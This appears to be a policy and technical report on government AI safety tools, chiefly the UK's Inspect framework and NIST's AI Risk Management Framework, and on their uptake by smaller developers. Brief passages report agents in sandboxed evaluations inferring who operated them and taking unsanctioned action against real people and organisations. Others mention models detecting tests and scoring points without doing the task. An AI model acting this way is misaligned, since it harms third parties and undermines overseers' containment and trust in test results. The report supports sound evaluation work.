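# Government AI safety tools and guidance for developers outside the leading labs

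## What do government AI institutes offer to developers outside the leading labs?

A government AI safety institute is a state body whose technical staff test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Several of these institutes, and some related state agencies, also publish some of their testing software, ready-made tests, and written advice on developing AI with less risk. Developers in any country may use most of this material for free and without asking permission. However, the institutes exist mainly to examine the most capable models, which a handful of companies make, and their value to other developers is much less certain.

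### Where the institutes came from

Government AI institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, backed by £100 million. That November, around the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The US institute has also been renamed and is usually called CAISI. Japan followed with its own institute in February 2024.

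*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that these three institutes were all technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their resources differed enormously. The American institute had about $10 million and a dozen staff at the time. Singapore gave the institute's role to an existing research centre, though its best-known offer to companies comes from the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to develop testing tools. China fits the pattern least well. The paper found a Chinese AI Safety Network with weak government links and little published work. The Chinese state instead reaches developers through regulators, standards committees and testing institutes.

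The institutes' lack of legal power was deliberate. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator" and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Araujo and colleagues argue that staying out of regulation kept the institutes small, quick and out of political fights. Elham Tabassi, then chief of staff of NIST's information technology laboratory, similarly argued in Nextgov/FCW's *How NIST is helping to guide the government conversation on AI* (2023) that companies trust the agency because it cannot punish them. The European Union instead gave its AI Office the power to request information from model providers and apply sanctions, as the OECD notes.

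Access that depends on goodwill has proved unreliable. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading labs to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor action when public and company assessments differ.

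That dispute concerns the leading labs. The institutes' lack of power also matters for smaller developers, because nobody requires them to use the free software or notices if they don't.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and open weights

The institutes' basic activity is evaluation, which means testing in a structured way what a model or AI system can do or tends to do. In a simple evaluation, the tester gives a model several hundred questions or tasks, scores each answer by a fixed rule and reports the share it got right. Harder evaluations let the model act as an agent, with access to a command line or a web browser, and check whether it can do things like break into a practice network. Because the tasks and scoring stay the same, a tester can repeat the evaluation on the next model and compare the results.

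In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. The process is less orderly than an evaluation because testers change their approach as they learn what works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. If an evaluation showed that a chatbot refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests from a standard list, a red team would try to find wording that gets it to comply with all 100.

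A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add a filter after release or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the company can't do either for copies people have already downloaded, and a user with modest skill can train the model to stop refusing requests.

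### Three groups of developer

Developers outside the leading labs have very little in common, and their needs differ enough that a tool that suits one may be useless to another.

Application developers build products on models that someone else made. A small bank, for example, might build a customer-service assistant on a purchased model. Financial-industry experts interviewed for *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) expected smaller institutions to rely more on vendors because they have less capacity to develop or adapt AI themselves, though these experts came from large organisations and were describing their smaller competitors. The bank needs to know whether the assistant gives wrong advice about overdrafts or leaks one customer's details to another, and has little use for a test of biological weapons knowledge. It would also struggle to evaluate the assistant properly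 in its own setting because, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out, companies that deploy other people's AI rarely have the developer's data, logs and model access needed to do so.

Small model developers train their own models, which are well behind the frontier. A good example is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle that publishes the training data and code for its OLMo model alongside the weights. Such teams know their models thoroughly but lack money and staff.

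The last group makes strong open-weight models that trail the frontier by months. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On cyber tasks, that model and another Chinese one, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*; through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These companies do have engineers and computing power, but they need tests for dangerous capabilities before release, because they can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

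### What a state can supply

A government can help with safety testing in four ways, and they differ in who does the work.

A government AI institute can publish software, such as Inspect, the testing framework that UK AISI has offered for free since 2024. The developer still has to install it, choose the tests, pay for the runs and interpret the scores. Written guidance takes even more work to use, because the developer must turn general advice into a procedure. The best-known example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from January 2023.

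Governments can also test models themselves. They need the company's cooperation to test a closed model, but they can download an open-weight model and test it without asking. For example, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's mission page, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2 among the center's recent work. The developer of an open-weight model then gets a result it may not have asked for, after the model is already public.

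Finally, the state can make something compulsory. The table shows roughly where the four countries stand.

| | Software | Guidance | Tests the state runs | Binding requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Inspect, with a library of ready-made tests | UK AISI's Engineering Playbook and papers on method | Leading closed models, often before release; open-weight models | No general AI safety law |
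| US | Dioptra, NIST's test bed for attacks on models | AI Risk Management Framework | CAISI's assessments of American and foreign models | No broad federal law; some state laws on frontier developers |
| Singapore | AI Verify and Moonshot toolkits | Governance framework for generative AI | Joint exercises with other governments; pairs firms with private testers | No general AI law |
| China | OpenCompass, from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI Safety Governance Framework | Testing by state-linked institutes | Security assessment and filing for many public generative AI services |

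The last column needs careful reading. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Congressional Research Service found no US federal statute giving broad authority over AI. California's SB 53 is a frontier AI law, so it does not cover most of the developers described above. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines its implementation. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. Officials had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so small developers could not use it even as advice.

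British ministers hold that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, according to one minister's answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On that view, the small bank answers to its financial regulator, not to an AI body. The government has since begun to consider using a cyber security bill to set rules on serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but the details are undecided. Of the four, only China attaches a general legal duty to releasing ordinary generative AI products.

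### Why should a state pay for this?

The first argument for public provision is that it saves developers engineering time. Evaluating a model requires tests, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, a way to log and limit calls to model providers, and somewhere to host large models. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, describes this as work that every serious team has been doing from scratch. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates frontier models, replaced its in-house software with Inspect after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that Apollo's engineers would have needed months to write. A firm with no evaluation staff would presumably save more time, if it would otherwise have built its own tools.

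Safety testing mostly benefits people other than the developer who does it. If a small developer discovers that its model helps people write malware and spends a month fixing it, the people who gain are the would-be victims, few of whom are customers. Meanwhile, a competitor that skipped the test ships a month earlier. A firm that weighs only its own interest will therefore test less than the public would want. Testing software is also expensive to build but costs almost nothing to copy. Economists would recognise this combination as a standard case for public funding.

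The UK government also argued in 2023 that only governments can evaluate risks to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. This is plausible for biological and chemical weapons. But a state is unlikely to put such knowledge in a public repository, so small developers may see the results of these tests without seeing the tests themselves.

Shared testing software helps less than it first appears to, because developers still have to pay to run it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen dramatically, while the overall cost of benchmarking has held steady or risen. For some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, had reached thousands of dollars. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), even volunteers who contribute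 tests to a shared library often save money by checking their work on a random 10–20% of the data, or on as much as $100 will cover.

Running costs are harder to meet outside rich countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources, and adds that providers charge in dollars while local currencies fluctuate. Speakers of less common languages also pay more for each unit of useful output. A developer in Nairobi who downloads a free tool from London still has to pay most of these costs.

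Publishing evaluation results helps somewhat, because others then don't have to repeat the runs. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which presents a shared store of such results, estimates that reproducing them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the expensive agent tests. But developers can learn little from other people's results about a model they have just trained or altered.

The opposing worry is that free tools may reach only people who already care about testing, since a developer who sees no reason to test will not start just because the tools are free. The users whom the AI Security Institute names are Apollo Research and METR, both specialist evaluators, along with other government institutions. None is a small company that took up testing because the software was free. The Institute's blog post names only two users and may have picked the most impressive ones, but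 the pattern is what a sceptic would predict.

Which side is right depends on what stops a given developer from testing, and that probably varies by group. Public software best suits a small model developer that wants to test but cannot afford to build its own testing tools. The bank may be willing to test too, but it needs help choosing a system. Stevie Bergman of CAISI described this need in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), saying that adopters of AI systems need to be equipped to judge which one suits their purpose. If a well-funded open-weight company releases a model without testing it, the obstacle is more likely a lack of motivation than cost, since the company could write its own tests. Free software does little to change that motivation.

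### Available, downloaded, run, acted on

Answering this question requires evidence of what developers do. Adoption of a public tool has four stages: the tool is available, someone downloads it, someone runs it on a model, and someone acts on the result. Claims about these tools often treat evidence of one stage as evidence of another.

A tool's availability is easy to establish but shows very little about its use. The *Inspect* entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools describes the software's features at some length but lists no use cases. Apollo and METR plainly use Inspect, but nobody has to fill in the catalogue's form, so a tool can have a full public description and no public record of use.

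Institutions like to quote download counts, but software registries count file transfers, which are weak evidence of use. Many programming teams have automated systems that rebuild and check their code after every change, and these may fetch the same package dozens of times a day. Mirror sites copy whole packages, and other software may install a tool as a component without the user knowing. Counts can also be too low, since a company that keeps one internal copy for fifty engineers may show up as a single download. Because the count doesn't show whether the downloader was a start-up, a student or a government, or whether anyone tested a model, even a million downloads would be evidence for the second rung only.

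The third rung requires evidence of an actual test: a score in a model's documentation, a published log, or a statement like Apollo's. It also matters whose model was tested. An evaluator that runs Inspect on a leading lab's system is using the tool, but this isn't evidence of safety practice at smaller developers. The 240 or so people who have contributed code to Inspect are clearly engaged with it, but they may not have a model of their own to test.

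The highest level of use, where a test result changes what a developer does, is the hardest to document. It requires evidence of a change, such as a postponed release, a retrained refusal or a dropped feature, and some reason to think the test result caused it. Companies seldom publish this, partly because it means admitting that an earlier version had a fault. The effect of a reassuring result is even harder to trace, because a developer who read the scores carefully and went ahead leaves the same public record as one who never looked at them.

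## How does the UK's Inspect framework work, and who uses it?

Inspect is free software for running evaluations of language models. UK AISI uses it for many of its tests of frontier systems and released it in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell the code. Any competent programmer could write a script that sends questions to a model and counts the right answers, but Inspect also handles retrying failed calls, switching between models, containing a model that runs code, and keeping a record that someone else can check.

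### A chatbot test from prompt to score

An evaluation in Inspect is a "task" with three parts, which UK AISI's *Tutorial* introduces through short working programs. The dataset is a list of samples, each pairing an input for the model with a target that describes a good answer. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. The scorer grades that answer against the target.

Suppose a small bank has built a customer-service assistant on a purchased model. An employee starts by writing 200 customer questions in a spreadsheet. One input is "I went £40 over my limit yesterday, what will that cost me?" The target beside it is "Daily interest, no fixed fee. Must not promise a refund."

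The solver for this test puts the bank's standing instructions to the assistant before the question, then calls the model. Inspect sends the text to the company that hosts the model and stores the reply. The employee names the model in the command that starts the run, so to try the same 200 questions on a rival model, they only have to change that name.

Because the bank's answers are free text rather than multiple choice, the scorer uses a grading model to check whether each one matches the target. By default, Inspect uses the model under test as the grader. The bank should choose a different one, since a model that answers overdraft questions incorrectly will probably grade them incorrectly too. Someone at the bank should also read a few dozen of the grades.

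Suppose the assistant gets 184 of the 200 questions right, or 92%. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which here is about 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 88% to 96%.

The bank then rewords its instructions and the score rises to 190, a gain of three percentage points. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, by the maintainers of Inspect's test library, recommends comparing two such runs question by question. If the new wording fixed ten answers and broke four, the average difference per question is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.019. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.6 to +6.6 percentage points, so the bank can't yet tell whether the rewording helped. Treating the two runs as unrelated would give a wider interval, from about −1.8 to +7.8. Models also vary in how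 they answer the same question, and Inspect can repeat every sample several times to measure that variation.

So far the bank has tested a copy of its assistant, made of the model and the instructions. If the real product also searches the bank's help pages before answering, the copy leaves out that search, which is a likely source of errors. According to the OECD catalogue entry, Inspect can run outside agents, so an engineer could connect the actual product, but that takes real programming.

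### Tools and sandboxes

Many assistants can also act, for example by looking up an account. In Inspect, a tool is a Python function that the model may call, with a plain description of each input. The bank could write a function that looks up balances in a database of invented customers. In one sample, a customer named Ann asks for Bob's balance, and the scorer checks whether Bob's balance appears in the reply.

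When a model can use tools, a single sample can take many turns. The model works out what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. The user can set that limit in messages, tokens, time or money. A small developer would be wise to set a spending limit before leaving a test to run overnight.

Some tools let the model run any code. In a hacking exercise from the *Tutorial*, the model gets a command line on a Linux machine and has to find hidden text. Inspect runs such commands in a sandbox, usually a Docker container, which is a walled-off environment on the tester's computer. In August 2025, UK AISI explained in a description of its sandboxing toolkit that the program controlling the test stays outside the sandbox and sends each command in. At the time, UK AISI was mainly concerned about agents accidentally damaging infrastructure, but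 it was also considering the possibility that a future agent would try to reach Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox.

UK AISI's experience since then should worry anyone planning to run these tests with fewer staff. According to UK AISI's *Blog*, researchers placed an agent in a sandbox on the institute's platform in spring 2026, and despite countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred who was operating it. Later that year, the institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, it published an update on its security changes and acknowledged that work remained.

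This matters little for the overdraft test, where the model can only read invented balances, but a lot for a company testing whether its new open-weight model can hack. The company can download the sandboxing software, but it also needs people to watch the runs and notice if an agent reaches the internet.

### Logs and Inspect Scout

Every run produces a log with the full text of each exchange, the tool calls and the scores. The user can read it in a browser or load it as a table for statistics. Reading logs is tedious but often changes how the user interprets a score. The bank's 16 failures might all be wrong advice, or they might mostly be refusals to answer harmless questions about debt, which would need a different fix.

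Inspect Scout automates part of the work of reading transcripts. UK AISI developed it with Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by Inspect's creator, J.J. Allaire. The user writes a "scanner", which is often a question that another model answers about each transcript, such as whether the assistant refused to help. Scout comes with scanners for refusals, for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and for attempts to use tools that don't exist.

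UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven steps. The analyst defines a broad question, organises the transcripts, reads some by hand, narrows the question to signals that a scanner could find, writes the scanner, checks it against a known answer and then uses the results. To check the scanner, the bank's employee might label 50 transcripts by hand and see how often the scanner's results match those labels. An analyst in a hurry would probably skip this check and so would not know whether the scanner works.

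UK AISI has continued to add tools for evaluators. In 2026 it released optstop, which ends a test early where the estimate is already precise and spends the remaining runs where uncertainty is high. This may help developers who struggle to pay for model calls more than additional tests would.

### Ready-made tests

Inspect Evals is a library of evaluations that other people have written for Inspect. It held more than 70 in July 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026. They include GPQA, a set of hard science questions; Cybench, a set of hacking tasks; and AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent complies with harmful requests. A user can start most of the library's evaluations with one command.

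A decent laptop can run much of the inspect-evals library if the model runs elsewhere. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package page for the November release, recommends 100 gigabytes of free disk space. Most tests run in half a gigabyte of memory, though a few need 32 gigabytes.

Many of the tests come from research papers, and volunteers rewrite them for Inspect. They then run a frontier model on part of the data and investigate any difference of more than 5% from the published score. The maintainers favour tests that are hard for frontier models, which suits an institute that studies the frontier. But a small model developer may find that its model scores close to zero on the harder tests both before and after a change, so the scores don't show whether the change helped. An application developer is unlikely to find a test of its particular product in a general library. The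 questions are also public, so models may have been trained on them.

The library has also run on very little money. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that then managed it under contract to UK AISI, appealed to private donors for $50,000, which they supplied. It had asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, but UK AISI funded 1.2, down from 1.5.

According to the same appeal, users had complained that some tests crashed and others failed silently, for instance because a tool was set up wrongly or because the model had found a way to score points without doing the task. Users therefore ran their own checks before they trusted a result. This wasted time for UK AISI's engineers, but a small firm with no evaluation specialist might never notice a silent failure and would believe the score.

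Generality Labs, another London non-profit, now maintains the library. It accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, but anyone else can report faults and upload the logs. Evaluation authors can still list tests they host themselves. The change might improve quality, but it probably also makes it harder for an unknown developer to get a correction into the shared code.

### The Engineering Playbook

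UK AISI followed Inspect with the Engineering Playbook in June 2026. It documents the rest of the institute's testing infrastructure in five layers and links to any public code. The last column of this table is a judgement about who outside the leading labs would need each layer.

| Layer | What it covers | Who would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | The testing framework itself, with results that others can reproduce and compare | All three groups of developer |
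| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the test | Anyone whose agents run code |
| Connect | A checkpoint between staff and model providers, for auditing and cost control | Firms where several people call paid models |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power, and a route to a finished application | Teams that test every week |
| Scale | Hosting the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer | Makers of strong open-weight models, who mostly have this already |

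Apollo Research and METR, two of Inspect's best-known users, had each built their own evaluation software before they moved to Inspect. This supports UK AISI's claim that serious teams build such software from scratch, though UK AISI has an interest in saying so.

The AI Security Institute says a lone researcher can use individual components, while an organisation can copy the whole design, in effect "building their own AISI". Few application developers would want to copy all of it. The bank, for example, needs only the first layer, perhaps a little of the second, and a spending limit.

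### Specialist evaluators and governments

The known users of Inspect are mostly specialist evaluators and government institutes, which is roughly the audience its creator had in mind. Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, described its purpose as collaboration among researchers, safety organisations, governments and frontier model providers. He did not list small developers, although Say, in *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*, reported at the launch that the software was for testers in both the public and private sectors.

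Apollo Research's switch to Inspect is the best-documented case of adoption. *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, published in November 2024, gave the arguments for and against. The company already had a lightweight framework that suited it well and had run tens of thousands of samples through it. Moving meant spending weeks rewriting old tests, having less say over design and waiting longer for new features. The benefits were shared effort and easier exchange of tests with partners. UK AISI often cites the features that Apollo would have needed months to build, but Apollo's post says it expected Inspect to add these in future.

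Good support also helped persuade Apollo to use Inspect. The Inspect team often answered Apollo's complex questions within minutes or hours, and added many of the features it asked for by the next morning. But Apollo was a heavy user whose needs overlapped with the institute's own, so a start-up with a question about its chatbot should probably not expect the same level of support.

METR has gone further by winding down development of its own tool, *Vivaria*, and advising new projects to consider Inspect instead. It has also built Hawk, a platform that runs Inspect evaluations in the cloud, and METR's own installations use lightly modified copies of the UK software. Hawk is also free, but its GitHub page had only 52 stars by August 2026, so very few organisations seem interested in infrastructure at that scale.

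The United States is the clearest government user after the UK. A UK AISI engineer quoted in Arcadia Impact's appeal says that CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. According to NIST, CAISI also worked with Scout's developers to design Scout's features. In Canada, the Vector Institute, a research body that helped found Inspect Evals, uses the library to run its public model leaderboard.

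The strongest evidence about who uses Inspect Evals comes from its maintainers' attempts to find out what users wanted. In June 2025 they interviewed more than a dozen people who work on evaluations, and the employers they named were Apollo, UK AISI, the research group Epoch AI, and the universities of Cambridge and Oxford. That September they asked all Inspect Evals users for feedback, and received detailed replies from six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI. Small firms may be less likely to answer such requests, but if hundreds of them relied on the library, at least one would probably have sent a complaint.

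Inspect's code contributions come from a wider community. According to UK AISI, Inspect had a little over 50 contributors in November 2024, including frontier labs and other safety institutes. By June 2026 it had more than 240. But *Inspect Extensions*, UK AISI's list of add-ons from the same month, suggests that this community has quite a small core. UK AISI and Meridian Labs made 14 of the 26 add-ons, and most of the others came from evaluation groups such as METR and Redwood Research or from individual programmers.

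The leading labs are also involved, partly as suppliers of tools. Anthropic wrote Petri, which tests how a model behaves in invented scenarios, and UK AISI listed it among the frameworks for Inspect. In May 2026 Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that no single lab would control it, IT Brief New Zealand reported. One benefit of a common framework is that developers outside the leading labs can now use a frontier lab's testing methods for free.

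Download figures are almost no help in working out who uses these tools. In May 2026, *inspect-scout*, a page on the package-tracking site depscope, showed about 138,000 weekly downloads of Scout, a specialist tool for reading test transcripts. That is implausibly many for people downloading the tool to use it themselves.

### Smaller and foreign developers

Smaller developers are more likely to use Inspect through another product than directly. The most important of these products come from Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models. Its evaluation toolkit, *Lighteval*, can run tests in about ten ways and lists Inspect as the preferred one. Developers who use that option are running British government software, perhaps without having heard of UK AISI.

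In February 2026 Hugging Face also launched a feature that collects test scores and displays them on each model's page. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the owner of a benchmark describes the test in a file format based on Inspect's, so that others can repeat it. The first benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which measure knowledge and reasoning, so a developer could report a score for every one without testing for safety. Developers can also hide results for their own models.

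Groq, which sells access to models running on its own chips, has built another toolkit on Inspect. Sah's *openbench* (2025) offers more than 95 benchmarks, mainly in subjects like mathematics, coding and science, and is advertised as giving a first result within a minute of installation. It was still an alpha release, an early version that may change quickly.

Rootly, an ordinary software company that makes tools for handling outages, added to this toolkit one of its own tests of how well models do reliability engineering. It shared only half of the accompanying data, to reduce the risk that models would be tuned to the questions. The test is close to what the bank needs, which is a way to compare models on its own kind of work. But Rootly's test measures competence, so it does not show that an application developer used Inspect to look for harmful behaviour or changed a product because of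 what it found.

There is even less evidence that foreign model developers use Inspect. UK AISI's *Model Providers* lists built-in support for DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies, and for Mistral of France. Testers anywhere can therefore use Inspect to test these companies' models, but the list doesn't show whether the companies run Inspect themselves.

A better sign would be a model card or technical report in which a developer says it used Inspect to produce its scores. A search of research papers found no such reports from non-frontier developers, including Chinese ones. One search is weak evidence, because it misses model cards published elsewhere and many reports give scores without naming the software.

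A developer who does test may also have good reasons not to use Inspect. *Every Eval Ever* lists it as one of three widely used frameworks, alongside Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. Scores from different frameworks may not be comparable, which makes switching harder. According to the same paper, Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored 63.7 on a popular knowledge test in one framework and 48.8 in another. A small model developer that switched after two years with one tool would have to rerun its old models to compare them with new ones.

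Makers of open-weight models publish little about safety testing of any kind. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign of rigorous safety evaluations in the public disclosures of the leading open-weight developers. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 included a brief safety test, and DeepSeek had reported none for its models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also found sparse reporting on most technical safeguards.

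Hugging Face may eventually make such testing easier to see. According to its documentation, it gives a "verified" badge only to scores from tests run with Inspect on its own computers. If small developers begin to use Inspect for safety tests and choose to display the results, those badges could show who ran which test on which model.

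## Do smaller firms use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

A search for surveys from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured how many small firms use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The framework is a guide to organising the work around testing with tools like Inspect, such as deciding who is responsible for an AI system, what could go wrong and what to do about a bad result. Small firms can carry out a fair amount of it, and some have legal or commercial reasons to do so.

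Congress asked NIST for the framework in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is written for organisations of every size and sector, including those that only buy AI. NIST is now revising it on White House orders.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

A 15-person company might sell employers a hiring assistant that uses a language model to read job applications and recommend whom to interview. The company pays a large developer for access to the model. The framework sorts the company's risk work into four functions.

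| Function | Purpose | Categories | Outcomes | Example at the hiring company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Assign responsibility and set rules for the whole organisation | 6 | 19 | One founder answers for the assistant's risks |
| Map | Work out what the system is for and whom it could harm | 5 | 18 | The company writes down which jobs the assistant may screen for |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | 4 | 22 | The company checks whether the assistant favours men |
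| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks | 4 | 13 | Staff know when and how to switch the assistant off |

Each function is divided into categories, and each category into outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories. Each of the 72 outcomes specifies a result but not how to achieve it. For Measure 2.11, for example, the result is that someone has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the findings. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve the outcomes.

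NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lets an organisation pick the outcomes that suit its resources, and describes the actions as neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence. Most users would set up the Govern function, then move on to Map, and then decide whether to go ahead with the system. If they go ahead, they continue with Measure and Manage.

NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. It advises stopping only when severe harm is already happening or a catastrophe is possible, and then only until someone can manage the risk. The framework gives the hiring company no figure for how much bias is too much.

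### The Generative AI Profile

NIST wrote the framework before most companies had used a chatbot. In July 2024 it added a companion volume, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that the model presents with confidence
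- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks of private data
- environmental damage
- harmful bias, and outputs that are too uniform
- poor interaction between people and AI, such as over-reliance
- misinformation and disinformation
- weaker computer security
- breaches of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- components from suppliers whom nobody has checked

NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, and kept to those for which it saw evidence at the time.

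The Profile then lists 212 suggested actions, each with a code and the risks it addresses. Of these, 58 are under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. The draft had more than 400, according to Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*. The final actions fall under 49 of the framework's 72 outcomes, so a company that wants suggestions for the other 23 also has to consult the Playbook.

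The choice of actions reflects the interests of the working group that advised NIST, which focused on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance. Provenance means tracking where text, sound or video came from and who has altered it. Dozens of the actions concern provenance, and they would be much more useful to a company that makes synthetic video than to one that ranks job applicants.

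### What a 15-person company can do

The table takes 12 of the suggested actions and sorts them by whether the hiring company could carry them out.

| Suggested action | Code | Can the company do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure performance across demographic groups | MS-2.11-002 | Yes, with old or invented applications |
| Review the bought model's documentation | MG-3.1-005 | Yes, if the maker publishes any |
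| Consider telling people that they are dealing with AI | MP-5.1-003 | Yes, with a notice to applicants |
| Set criteria for switching the system off | MG-2.4-004 | Yes, on one page before launch |
| Record errors and near misses | MG-4.3-002 | Yes, in a shared spreadsheet |
| Assess training data for bias, private data and other problems | MS-2.6-002 | Only with the maker's help |
| Verify that the training data has no needless duplicates | MS-2.10-003 | Only with the maker's help |
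| Work out how much of the training data is synthetic | MS-2.11-005 | Only with the maker's help |
| Document the model's data sources and training process | MG-3.2-003 | Only with the maker's help |
| Set up a team with a wide range of skills and backgrounds | MP-1.2-001 | Hardly, with 15 people |
| Use evaluators who did not help develop the model | MS-1.3-003 | Hardly, if every engineer worked on the assistant |
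| Use advice from a board or committee on deployment | MG-3.2-007 | Only if it creates one |

The fairness test is probably the most valuable of these, and it is cheap. The company could take 300 old applications and make two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Suppose the assistant recommends an interview for 150 of the men's copies (50%) and 132 of the women's (44%). It recommends only the man's copy for 27 applications and only the woman's copy for 9. The average difference is (27 − 9)/300, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 10 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

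This tests only the effect of a name. An assistant that ignores names may still mark people down for a career break, which more women than men have taken. NIST also lists general measures of fairness. Demographic parity compares the rates at which the assistant recommends real applicants from different groups. Equalized odds checks whether it recommends men and women equally often among people who would do the job well, and equally often among people who would do it badly. The company will struggle to calculate equalized odds, because employers only find out how well someone does a job if they hire that person.

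Several other actions require information that only the model's maker has. NIST suggests that customers negotiate contracts allowing them to evaluate a supplier's processes, but a company of 15 has little bargaining power with a large AI developer. Building on an open-weight model would not help much, since most developers do not disclose their data sources. The Allen Institute's OLMo is an exception, and the company could inspect its training data, but NIST points out that such collections may be too large for people to vet.

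The staff shortage is harder to fix. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the suggested actions may require experience in organisational governance, AI system design and testing. Our hiring company might have only one person who knows about testing, and that person probably built the assistant. A colleague from sales would count as independent and could run the fairness test, but might not notice if it was badly designed.

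Some of the suggested actions, such as developing certification programmes or verifying that carbon offsets work, are far beyond a company this size. NIST says that not every action applies to everyone, but in a small company, someone with other work still has to read all 212 and decide which ones apply.

### What the surveys measure

Companies describe their use of the framework in terms that are easy to confuse. If the hiring company's practices are "influenced by" the AI RMF, an engineer may have read it and borrowed the idea of an error log. "Aligned with" usually means that someone has matched the company's policies to NIST's outcomes, much as Singapore has mapped its own government framework to NIST's. A founder could do this alone in an afternoon without changing the assistant. A company has "implemented" the framework if it has chosen outcomes, assigned people to achieve them and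 kept records of the work, such as the results from those 300 applications.

All of these would count as a yes to the survey question "Do you use the NIST AI RMF?" Finding out whether the company changed its product would take a further question.

The nearest figure comes from RSM, an accounting and consulting firm that surveys mid-sized companies. TechInformed reported that 35% of executives in RSM's 2026 research had a formal AI governance framework, which could be NIST's, an international standard or a short set of internal rules. More of them, 51%, said they trained staff in responsible AI use, and 46% monitored how their AI performed. In RSM's *AI risks and governance* (2026), John Huyette, a principal at the firm, was surprised that more companies were not using existing frameworks such as NIST's. RSM advises companies on AI governance, so it has some interest in finding a gap, but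 Huyette's impression is consistent with the survey figures.

If only about a third of mid-sized companies have any formal framework, the share of small firms that have implemented NIST's is probably well below that, though this is a guess based on a different population. *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance* (Mousicos, 2026), which reports on another study, describes small and medium-sized businesses that build their own AI tools without suitable controls, which is consistent with this guess.

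Small firms seem to want help with AI. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* reports a survey of 1,256 participants in the bank's small-business programme, conducted by Babson College and David Binder Research in January and February 2026. While 93% said AI had been good for their business, only 14% had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 73% said they would benefit from more training and resources. People who have joined a business programme are probably keener on training than most owners, and their answers concern using AI rather than controlling its risks.

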